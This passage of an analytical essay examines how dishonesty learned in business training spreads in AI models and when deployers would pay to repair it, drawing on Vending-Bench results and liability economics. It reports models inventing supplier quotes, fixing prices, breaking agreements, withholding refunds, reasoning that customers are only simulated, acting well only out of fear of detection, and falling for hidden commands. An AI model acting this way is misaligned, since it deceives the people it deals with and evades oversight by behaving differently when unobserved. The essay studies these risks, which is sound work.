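Opus 4.8 bargained poorly. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. This difference greatly affects profit when margins are thin. If a bottle costs $1.50 and sells for $2.15, the seller keeps 65 cents. At half the cost, the seller keeps $1.40, more than twice as much. Opus 4.8's honesty may well explain some of this loss, although an honest model can still collect real quotes, order in bulk or walk away.

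Opus 4.8's other losses are harder to attribute to honesty. It sent roughly thirty times more money to fraudulent wholesalers than Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there after sales had stopped, reasoning that its product was premium. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. No ethical rule requires any of this behavior.

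Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to scams and weaker negotiating. The scam losses make sense if the discarded training had taught Opus 4.7 to resist hostile agents. Opus 4.8 was also somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to hidden commands in several of Anthropic's other tests, which were run without its separate safeguards. A purchasing agent needs to resist such attacks whether or not it bluffs. So the repair lowered earnings partly because the same training had taught both a useful defense and a harmful habit, and Anthropic discarded all of it.

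Memory may explain some of the earnings gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. A model on Vending-Bench can keep only so much text in view, and it has to compress its history when it reaches the limit. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens (the word fragments that a model produces while thinking) as Opus 4.7 did, and compressed its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it forgot more as a result, which would explain why its balance almost doubled when it reasoned less. The gap between the two models shrank from $7,945 at Max effort to $2,184 at High, although part of that came from Opus 4.7 doing worse at High. Quoting only the Max figures would therefore greatly overstate what better conduct costs.

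Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's other capability tests, so the drop did not reflect a generally weaker model. On AutomationBench, where an agent carries out office workflows in sales, finance and other departments, it scored 15.5% against 9.9%. But it also did poorly on Blueprint-Bench 2, Andon Labs' test of spatial reasoning. Dishonesty doesn't help on that test, so something unrelated to the model's honesty had gotten worse.

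The Opus 4.8 results support a modest version of the claim that repair weakens the target behavior. Removing the training made the model worse at bargaining. It is unknown how much of the lost skill depended on deception, and the share could be small.

### Fable 5 misbehaved and earned less

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 twelve days after Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a partial return to the earlier conduct. The model lied to a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted it a lower price. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could control the competitor's prices.

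Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Andon Labs then ran 24 more simulations of other businesses, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This suggests that Fable 5 is more prone to collude, but a gap this wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. The extra emails don't fully explain the gap, because the share of Fable 5's emails that tried to coordinate prices was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

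Despite this conduct, Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort level, and in the Arena it finished behind both GPT-5.5 and the better-behaved Opus 4.8. Fable 5's results, unlike Opus 4.8's, varied little with effort. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists High as its best effort setting.

Fable 5 shows that a deployer can easily end up with neither good conduct nor good earnings, although Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 alone might suggest that it has to choose between them. A model can propose cartels all year and still run its business badly, because bad conduct does not give it the skills that Opus 4.8 lacked.

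### Opus 5 and its rivals

Claude Opus 5 followed in late July 2026 and set another record. Its average balance in the single-player version was $11,182, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives that figure for the competitive version, but TechFeed's balances for that version, called Arena, are all much lower. The new record was only about 2% above Opus 4.7's result, a difference that is probably too small to be meaningful with so few runs.

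In the Arena, Opus 5 invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It went into wholesaling without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. At one point it recognized that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but it later proposed similar arrangements. It broke 11 agreements with rivals across all the runs, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. After breaking one with Kimi K3, it kept quiet for a week while both competitors undercut Kimi K3's prices.

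The count of broken agreements isn't adjusted for how many agreements each model made, and a model that makes more has more to break. Breaking a price-fixing agreement also tends to help customers, who pay less as a result. Broken agreements are still a sign that a company could not rely on the agent's word.

The Arena rewards this kind of betrayal. In an episode reported by TechCrunch and quoted by Reece (2026), the models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. If three sellers hold the price and share the customers equally, each earns 65 cents a bottle on a third of the sales. If one of them charges a cent less, it earns 64 cents on nearly all the sales, almost three times as much, until the others respond. The simulation probably exaggerates this reward, because real shoppers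 don't all switch machines over a penny.

Sol won these Arena runs with a balance of about $7,400, while Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Kimi K3 about $3,200, TechFeed reports. Sol also paid more in refunds, $655 over six runs compared with $8.54 for Opus 5. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring complaints would save money without a clear penalty. If both models received similar complaints, withholding refunds saved Opus 5 about $108 per run, or 1.5% of its final balance. That gain is small, and the same conduct could drive away customers in a real business.

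GPT-5.5 is a better example of success without collusion. Andon Labs reports that it finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in one set of Arena runs and ahead of Fable 5 in another, and that it never accepted an offer to fix prices in the runs with Fable 5. A model could therefore beat Fable 5 without price fixing, Fable 5's most conspicuous tactic, though this doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 told suppliers the truth or paid every refund.

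### Models that know they are in a simulation

A model that knows it is playing a business game might consider deception no more dishonest than bluffing at poker. Fable 5 explicitly reasoned this way when it considered not paying money it owed to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". If models lie only when they are sure that nobody can be hurt, their conduct on Vending-Bench is weak evidence of how they would treat a real supplier.

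The same awareness can make a model look better than it is. Opus 4.8 often realized that it was in a simulation, and sometimes wondered what punishments the designers had built in. It turned down one offer to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules." Andon Labs concluded that when Opus 4.8 refused to act unethically, it seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused to collude because it considered collusion wrong. An agent that behaves well out of caution might behave worse in a real market where it expects no one to check.

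Fable 5's behavior gives some support to this concern. It would lie and fix prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not on how much harm it does. If so, inventing a quote would fall within those limits, because suppliers can rarely check one.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 leave it uncertain how much recognizing a test affects the model's behavior. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Opus 4.8 could tell records of real use from artificial copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, its behavior changed only modestly. This is reassuring about Opus 4.8, but those experiments did not involve running a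 business for a year.

Petersson rejects the idea that misconduct is harmless when a model knows it is in a simulation. According to TechFeed, he argues that nobody has shown that models can tell a benchmark from real operations as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life. Opus 4.7 lends his argument some support, because its business training was presumably artificial too and Anthropic says that training still contributed to dishonesty.

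### Whether Opus 4.8 is a precedent

The release of Opus 4.8 is direct evidence against the claim that a company will keep harmful behavior because it is useful. Anthropic found that the behavior had spread, traced the spread to a block of training, removed that block and published the lower score beside the old one. Anthropic mentions no regulator in its account of the decision. A skeptic can fairly say that responsible companies should be expected to act this way, and that the argument about incentives underrates them.

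But Anthropic had little to lose, because it sells a general-purpose model and Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 at nearly everything else. It could also advertise the improvement in honesty. *Claude Opus 4.8* (Willison, 2026) quotes the release announcement, which named honesty as one of the most prominent improvements. Customers benefit because Opus 4.8 was much less likely than earlier models to leave flaws in its code unreported. If the dishonesty from business training had also affected those customers, Anthropic had an ordinary commercial reason to remove it.

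The software company that sells the purchasing agent is in a different position because bargaining is its whole product. If a new version paid suppliers twice as much as the old one, the manufacturer would notice in its first month of invoices, and better coding or more honest reports would not make up for the difference. So Opus 4.8 is good evidence about developers with broad products but much weaker evidence about specialists.

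The return of the misconduct in Fable 5 need not reflect a decision to reverse the repair, because Fable 5 came out so soon after Opus 4.8 that their training probably overlapped. Opus 5 came out eight weeks after Opus 4.8, which left more time to act on the earlier finding. Anthropic had said in May that it was working on training to improve business ability while keeping the model ethical. If Opus 5 received that training, it regained the business skill without the restraint, at least in the Arena.

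Anthropic may not have seen the problem in its own tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the model as the company's most aligned to date on an automated audit that covers many kinds of situations. Within days, Andon Labs reported invented quotes and broken agreements. Both results can be correct, because a broad audit gives little weight to any one setting. Dubiński and colleagues also showed that a model can pass general tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. The system card for Opus 4.8 had sections on Vending-Bench and Andon Labs' review, but the table of contents of the Opus 5 card lists neither.

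To measure how much a model earns by lying, a deployer could run it through the simulated year twice, the second time with an added instruction not to make false claims to suppliers or customers. The difference between the two final balances would be a more direct measure than any comparison between releases. There is some reason to think the instruction would work. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which a clear rule against coercion reduced the worst behavior in all the models tested. Wei and colleagues found that listing forbidden tactics failed once further training rewarded persuasion, but Vending-Bench involves no further training.

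## How a deployer weighs repair against keeping the product

A deployer that has found spillover can keep the product as it is, repair it fully, repair only the problems its tests detect, or withdraw it. The software company that sells the purchasing agent has more to lose from a repair than Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, but a simple calculation shows when repair would still be in the company's interest.

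### When a full repair pays

The calculation needs six quantities, all covering the same period, such as the remaining life of the product. The dollar figures are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | What the product is worth to the deployer, before any losses from spillover | $10 million |
| r | Share of that value left after a full repair | 0.96 or 0.38 |
| C | Cost of the repair work | $0.2 million |
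| S | Loss that spillover causes the deployer itself, such as compensation to manufacturers that received false reports | $0.3 million |
| q | Chance that someone makes the deployer answer for the spillover | Unknown |
| L | What the deployer loses if that happens | $20 million |

Keeping the product is worth V − S − qL on average. If a full repair removes both the deployer's own losses and the risk of a penalty, repairing is worth rV − C. Repair is therefore the better choice when

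qL + S > (1 − r)V + C

The left side is what the spillover costs the deployer, and the right side is what the repair costs it, including lost value. Solving for q gives the break-even chance of a penalty:

q* = ((1 − r)V + C − S) / L

The two values of r are retention figures from Kaczér and colleagues' experiments with bad legal advice, 0.96 with selected safe data and 0.38 with a KL penalty. The company could use either method by training the agent again from its starting model. With r at 0.96, the repair costs $0.4 million in lost value and $0.2 million in work, and it saves $0.3 million in the company's own losses. The repair breaks even on the remaining $0.3 million if it avoids a 1.5% chance of losing $20 million. With r at 0.38, the lost value is $6.2 million and the break-even chance is 30.5%. Under the same law, the company might therefore repair the agent if it could use selected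 safe data, but leave it unrepaired if it had only the KL penalty.

Withdrawing the product has a value of zero in this calculation. It is better than keeping the product only if q is above 48.5%, and better than a full repair only if the repair leaves less than 2% of the value. A deployer acting in its own interest would rarely withdraw a profitable product that it could repair.

The formula covers only penalties for spillover, but inventing rival quotes may be unlawful too. A repair reduces that risk only to the extent that it weakens the bargaining. The deployer should therefore subtract from V the penalties it expects for the bargaining. Otherwise it will overestimate what it loses by repairing.

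### Value and measured retention

The r in the formula is a share of money, while the retention measured in laboratories is a share of behavior. The two can differ in either direction. Suppose only a share d of the agent's value comes from hard bargaining and the rest comes from handling routine contracts cheaply. If ρ is the measured retention and the routine work is unaffected,

r = 1 − d(1 − ρ)

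If d is 0.3, a retention of 0.38 leaves 81% of the value, and the break-even chance of a penalty falls from 30.5% to 8.8%. The loss would be even smaller if the agent could replace some of its bluffing with better preparation.

A repair that slightly weakens an agent's bargaining could also lose the software company a whole contract, because a manufacturer choosing between two agents may buy whichever gets lower prices. The repair may also damage skills unrelated to the misconduct, such as the resistance to scams that Opus 4.8 seems to have lost. The company would learn more by having the old and new versions negotiate similar contracts and comparing the savings than by counting how often each one bluffs.

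### Repairing only what the tests show

A cheaper repair removes the misbehavior that standard tests detect but may leave conditional misalignment behind. Let r′, C′, S′ and q′ be the values after such a superficial repair, with the penalty still at L. The superficial repair beats keeping the product when

(q − q′)L + (S − S′) > (1 − r′)V + C′

and it beats the full repair when

(r′ − r)V + (C − C′) > q′L + S′

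Suppose the superficial repair keeps 99% of the value, costs $50,000, leaves $0.2 million of the company's own losses and halves the chance of a penalty. These figures are invented too. The best choice then depends on the chance of a penalty without any repair:

| Best choice | If a full repair keeps 96% of value | If a full repair keeps 38% of value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the product | q below 0.5% | q below 0.5% |
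| Superficial repair | 0.5% to 2.5% | 0.5% to 60.5% |
| Full repair | q above 2.5% | q above 60.5% |

The superficial option makes a full repair less likely in both cases, and the drop is much larger when the full repair is expensive. The company may stop working on the problem when the test results come back clean, even without intending any deceit.

The result depends on the assumption that a clean test halves the chance of a penalty. If a regulator tested the agent in simulated negotiations, a good score on general questions would not protect the deployer, and with these figures the superficial repair would be slightly worse than doing nothing. But official tests can be narrow. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one (Polinsky and Shavell, *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, 2010).

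### Harm to third parties

The formula has no term for the harm that spillover does to third parties, such as a customer who never gets a refund or a freelancer whom the agent misleads about pay. That harm affects the decision only through the expected penalty, qL. Suppose the harm is $4 million and the chance of a penalty is 1%. A repair that keeps 96% of the value costs the company $0.6 million and prevents $4.3 million in losses to the company and third parties. But the repair saves the company only $0.5 million on average, so the company keeps the product as it is. The expected penalty would equal the harm only if L were $400 million.

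The formula also overstates what society loses from a repair. Some of V is money that the agent takes from suppliers, so if a repaired agent gets worse prices for the manufacturer, the suppliers gain what the manufacturer loses. The company counts its share of the manufacturer's lost savings but ignores the suppliers' gain.

Economists usually treat this as a question of how much care a firm takes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, defines the efficient level of care as the one that minimizes

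x + p(x)ℓ

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and ℓ is the harm an accident does. A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes has the same sum to minimize. If it pays for none, only x remains, and the cheapest choice is to take no care at all.

Customers can put some pressure on a firm to reduce risk even without the law. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's own customers from those that hurt outsiders. Customers who know about a risk will pay less for the product, so the firm has a reason to reduce it. Outsiders don't buy the product, so liability matters much more for them. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, draws mainly on theory and on industries such as chemicals and oil, but the distinction applies directly to the purchasing agent. A manufacturer that receives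 a false report can cancel its subscription, which a freelancer harmed by the agent cannot do.

Some harms are also unlikely to lead to a claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. For example, when an agent stalls refunds until customers give up, many people lose a little and few of them know that software was responsible. This lowers q even where the law is clear.

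### Companies that cannot pay

A larger penalty doesn't help if the company could never pay it. In Shavell's example, a party with $30,000 in assets might cause an accident that does $100,000 of harm. The party can lose no more than $30,000, so it treats the accident as if it would do only $30,000 of harm. Economists and lawyers call such a party judgment-proof.

In the deployer's formula, this replaces L with the smaller of L and A, where A is the most the company could lose. Suppose the software company pays out its profits as it earns them and has only $5 million left to lose. With r at 0.96, the break-even chance of a penalty rises from 1.5% to 6%. With r at 0.38, it rises to 122%, so the company would keep the agent even if a $20 million judgment were certain. Raising the penalty to $200 million would change neither break-even figure.

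Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, gives a much larger example in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and it can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last two columns, calculated from those figures, add the cost of each choice to the average loss, first for a developer that pays for damage only up to the limit of its assets, then for everyone.

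| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for the developer | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer does best with the basic measures, although the comprehensive ones would be far better for everyone.

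The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that negligence gives judgment-proof companies a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care removes their liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. A company with assets somewhat below the possible harm may then take full care, though one with very few assets still won't. In the purchasing agent example, a company that repaired the agent thoroughly and documented the work could expect to escape liability even if some spillover remained. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also helps a general counsel inside the company, who can tell its leaders that following best practice might save it from ruin.

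Insurance could help by turning a large, uncertain penalty into a regular premium, but judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's party with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have had to bear. Insurance can also make a company less careful if the insurer cannot observe its precautions. Trout reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from studies of environmental liability, along with evidence that compulsory insurance can help.

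The problem is probably most serious for small, specialized deployers. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies it to AI legal services, which often come from young companies with limited funds, and a company that sells only a negotiating agent may be in a similar position. A large company could easily pay for the damage from stalled refunds and false reports, which is far smaller than the damage from a true catastrophe. An article in Lawfare argues that no AI company could pay for such a catastrophe, comparing the possible damage with the estimated $16 trillion cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

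When a company fails, its owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout discusses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which this can make a company more careful than is efficient, if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival. If poor sales are the main threat, the company takes even less care than the simple judgment-proof theory predicts, because spending on safety makes failure more likely. Poor sales are probably the main threat to a young company with one aggressive product and few customers. Ramakrishnan adds that a company already facing a ruinous claim may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since another judgment would cost it little more.

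### Rivals that do not repair

Repair costs more when competitors keep selling unrepaired products. Suppose the repaired agent keeps 96% of its value for each manufacturer that stays, but one manufacturer in ten switches to a rival. Total value falls to 86%, and the chance of a penalty at which repair breaks even rises from 1.5% to 6.3%. If half the manufacturers switch, it rises to 25.5%. If every rival made the same repair, no manufacturer would have a reason to switch, so a company might support an industry-wide rule while refusing to act alone.

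El and Zou expect this kind of pressure to produce a race to the bottom, because the public bears most of the harm to society and deployers pay only if a court finds them liable. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar result in economic models. It cites work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that choose how fast to advance when both face the same risk of disaster. The race can continue forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. A seller of negotiating agents faces a related problem, because it cannot easily see whether its rivals have repaired their agents.

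Competition can also push the other way. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several firms that build products on one provider's language model. Accidents cost the firms money, as when a travel agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, and a firm can reduce them by training on more safety data. Before subtracting the contribution of the provider's own safety work, each firm's investment is

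k = (βbA / λ)^(1 / (1 + β))

Here b is the accident cost that more data can reduce, β is how quickly accidents decline as data is added, λ is the price of data, and A (not the assets in the earlier example) is how strongly a firm's profit depends on its costs. Competition makes firms invest more than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, and it ignores their losses. For five firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β at 1, Tsoy's formulas put each firm's investment at about 1.5 times the level that is best for the industry. Adding more firms limits this effect by reducing each firm's profit and therefore its investment.

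Tsoy assumes that safety work doesn't make the AI model less useful and that the firm bears the cost of accidents. The first assumption fails if repairing the purchasing agent weakens its bargaining. The second fails if the harm falls on third parties who never make a claim, in which case b is zero and the firm invests nothing in safety. Tsoy's model fits false reports to manufacturers much better, since the software company can lose customers over them. Competition could therefore lead sellers to fix behavior that harms their buyers but not behavior that harms only other people.

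The developer of the underlying model might be able to make a better repair, because it has access to the model's internals and could help every deployer at once. But Tsoy finds that the developer may also invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't fully reflect what its safety work is worth to deployers. Tsoy's economic model leaves out catastrophic risks.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites one study in which firms in more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, and a later one that contradicts it. Studies also found that firms with low operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. Pressure on profits may therefore matter more than the number of competitors.

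### Why a self-interested deployer might still repair

If the agent also deceives the manufacturer that uses it, S could be far higher than $0.3 million. Even with no risk of a penalty, repair pays once S exceeds $0.6 million if r is 0.96, or $6.4 million if r is 0.38. S could easily pass $0.6 million if a large manufacturer discovers that a year of savings reports was wrong and demands its money back.

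This is the strongest reason to expect repair, but it has two weaknesses. The company acts only on losses it knows about, and successful deception hides losses. It might also find a narrower repair that makes the agent honest only with the manufacturer, in which case a high S would not help a customer waiting for a refund.

Knowledge of the defect can also raise L. *The 6D effect*, a forum post about legal risk at technology companies, argues that a single email warning of a danger can make a company much more cautious, because the email may become evidence in a lawsuit. It cites *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a fatal-crash case in which evidence showed that Ford's leaders had ignored warnings about the Pinto's fuel system. Ramakrishnan notes that releasing a model despite knowing of a serious risk may justify punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation as punishment.

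If knowing about the behavior tripled the penalty to $60 million, the break-even chance would fall to 0.5% with r at 0.96 and to about 10% with r at 0.38. A company with only $5 million to lose would be unaffected. But L includes more than money paid to victims. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which reputational damage from litigation deterred misconduct more than financial penalties did. Internal warnings are especially damaging to a company's reputation. In a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the family alleged that OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

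Buyers may also prefer a repaired product. In the example, repair is worthwhile even without any risk of a penalty if it preserves at least 99% of the product's value, and a reputation for reliable reports could make up for a few lost concessions. Anthropic, for instance, advertised the honesty of Opus 4.8. But Trout reports that reputation becomes a weaker incentive as competition increases, and manufacturers that buy an agent to get lower prices may care only that it is honest with them.

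### Why a deployer might prefer not to know

If knowledge of a defect raises the penalty, the company may be better off without the knowledge. Let s be the chance that the agent has spillover and T the cost of a test that would reveal it. L₀ is the penalty for a company that didn't know, and L₁ is the penalty for one that knew and kept the product. A company that doesn't test and keeps selling expects to lose

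s(S + qL₀)

If it tests, it can choose the cheaper response to a bad result, so it expects to lose

T + s × min(S + qL₁, (1 − r)V + C)

Suppose s is 50%, T is $50,000, q is 3%, L₀ is $20 million and L₁ is $60 million. Without a test, the company expects to lose $450,000. If a repair would preserve 96% of the value, testing lowers the expected loss to $350,000, because the company would repair any fault it found. If a repair would preserve only 38%, testing raises the expected loss to $1.1 million, because the company would keep the faulty agent and face the higher penalty. A company is therefore more willing to look for faults, as well as to fix them, when repair preserves most of the value.

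This helps reconcile two common claims about liability. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a financial reason to identify risks and test for them before release. Ramakrishnan argues that it can discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks, which matters more in AI than in other fields because AI companies hold so much of the expertise. In the example, the first claim holds when the repair is cheap and the second when it is expensive.

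Companies can also test without keeping records. *The 6D effect* describes companies that steer discussions of risk away from email and other permanent media. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to cyber insurance, where insurers and policyholders sometimes find that lawyers limit liability better than safety engineers do. Companies then bury investigation results that could have helped prevent the next incident. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) raises the same concern about AI developers, whose commercial interests may keep them from studying or publicizing findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation.

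Requiring companies to disclose what they find can discourage them from looking. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm can pay to learn how harmful its product is, and buyers cannot tell a silent firm that found bad news from one that never looked. Suppose disclosure is voluntary, half of all products do $100 of harm and the rest do none, and half of the firms have tested. Firms with good results publish them. The silent firms are the untested ones, whose products do $50 of harm on average, and the tested ones with bad results. Buyers therefore expect about $67 of harm from a silent firm, so a firm with a bad result loses less by staying silent than by admitting to $100. Mandatory disclosure makes testing less attractive by removing the option to stay silent about a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending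 on how much testing the mandate discourages.

In that model, the people at risk are the buyers. Under strict liability they are compensated for any harm, so they no longer need to know the test results, and the disclosure rule makes no difference. When the victims are third parties, buyers may not care about the results. If they don't, a good result brings no extra sales, and the firm loses one of its main reasons to test.

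Penalties could instead be set to encourage testing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a proposal for safe harbors that would protect companies that report a risk before they have a remedy for it. This would lower L₁, the penalty when the company knew of the risk. Ramakrishnan suggests raising L₀, the penalty when it didn't know, through extra damages for developers that fail to investigate harms or to hire independent auditors. If the two penalties were equal, a company that found a problem would be no worse off than if it hadn't tested.

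Equal penalties would still not guarantee a repair. If both penalties were $20 million, keeping a faulty agent would cost the company $0.9 million on average, while a repair that kept 38% of the agent's value would cost $6.4 million. The company would keep the product whatever the test result, so it would have no reason to fear the test or to pay for it. A safe harbor that protected the company after it reported the fault and kept selling would make a repair even less likely.

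## Who can force the repair of a commercial product

The last step of the argument is that nobody with the power to force a repair uses it. Safety regulators, competition authorities, consumer protection agencies, courts, insurers and the developer of the underlying model all have some power over commercial software. Each must first learn about the behavior, and most can act only if it breaks a particular rule. Spillover is hard for them to act on because a model that has become generally less honest may do a little harm in many settings without clearly breaking a rule in any of them.

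In two US cases, authorities changed software that benefited its users at other people's expense. In both, a company had built in the behavior deliberately, so the cases are better evidence about whether a company can be made to give up something its customers want than about whether anyone would find and remove spillover.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, an early version offered three profiles (Chill, Average and Assertive), and the last two let the car roll through stop signs. This saved the driver a few seconds, but anyone crossing the road shared the risk.

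Tesla had designed the car to roll through some stop signs. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists the conditions. The driver had to have enabled the feature, and the intersection had to have stop signs on every side. The car had to be traveling below 5.6 miles per hour on roads with limits of 30 or less, with good visibility and no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the feature still appeared to violate state laws, and that attention on social media prompted NHTSA to question Tesla about it.

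Tesla met with NHTSA on January 10 and January 19, 2022. The day after the second meeting, it decided to recall 53,822 cars, although it knew of no crash or injury. A free software update disabled the feature. Tesla's report calls the decision voluntary, but NHTSA can order a recall when it finds a safety defect.

The regulator therefore removed a behavior that some customers had chosen, within days and without waiting for anyone to get hurt. This was easy because bystanders could see the car roll through the stop sign, the traffic law was clear, and Tesla could switch off one function without changing the rest of the system. A supplier, however, can't tell that a purchasing agent has invented its quotes, and the agent has no separate function for inventing them that could be switched off.

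### The "Mad Max" setting

The 2022 recall did not limit how aggressively later versions could drive. In February 2023, a much larger recall covered all 362,758 cars with the system. Fortune (2023) reported that US regulators had pressed for this recall because the software could drive improperly around intersections and did not always follow speed limits.

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, covering about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 reports of traffic violations with the system engaged, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports involved cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes.

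Tesla introduced a new profile called Mad Max the same month. Electrek reports that Tesla had used the name before, and quotes release notes describing "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, previously the fastest profile. Drivers said on social media that cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. According to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025), NHTSA responded that it was gathering information from Tesla and that the person behind the wheel was "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws.

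That December, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which asked about complaints, crash data, internal tests, every relevant software change, and whether Tesla plans a recall for any of those changes. The request defines the suspected defect in terms of traffic signals, signs and lane markings, and mentions neither Mad Max nor speed profiles. The investigation could still cover speeding, because the document that opened it allows for other kinds of violation.

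A company that ignores such a request risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million that a single continuing violation would take nearly 14 years to reach. Answering is slow even for a company that cooperates. Tesla asked for more time on some of the questions, and NHTSA extended the deadline from January 19 to February 23, 2026. Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand and was answering two other large requests from the agency. NHTSA has wide powers to obtain information, but a company can change its software several times before the agency has read the answers about an earlier version. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, notes that Tesla does not disclose how many driverless taxis it operates. In a June letter to the agency, Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a Reuters investigation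 and argues that the safety data NHTSA collects has dangerous gaps.

Tesla still offered its Mad Max driving profile in August 2026. *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes owners asking Tesla to bring back a setting that had let them choose their own top speed. Tesla's head of AI refused. Owners pay any speeding tickets, even though Tesla decides how fast each profile drives.

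NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency estimates that the petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, none of them a crash. Lambert reports that the agency has until about January 21, 2027 to decide whether to grant the petition. Granting it would open a formal investigation that could end in a recall.

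### Approval before sale

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator intervenes afterward. In Europe, an authority has to approve a system like Tesla's first. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, tested Tesla's system for more than a year and a half before approving it for the Netherlands.

The European version of Tesla's FSD is milder. It replaces profiles such as Mad Max with a maximum speed and an offset that lets the car exceed the limit by a set amount (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*). The Swedish Transport Administration objected even to that and recommended voting against EU-wide approval.

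*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 RDW approved Tesla's request to let FSD exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. Where the limit is 100 kilometers per hour, that lowers the top speed from 150 to 110. EU countries may vote on wider approval on December 15, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). Tesla probably made the change with that vote in mind. If so, the prospect of losing access to a market restrained the software more than a year of US questions about Mad Max did. Approval rules may not explain every difference between countries, though. The Driven tested the Australian version in June 2026 and listed four profiles, the fastest of which was Hurry.

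A safety regulator can act on aggressive or deceptive AI behavior that has spread widely if the behavior makes a product physically dangerous, whatever caused the change. But each regulator has authority over only certain kinds of product, and no US agency approves negotiating software before sale or can recall it for being dishonest.

### RealPage's rent software

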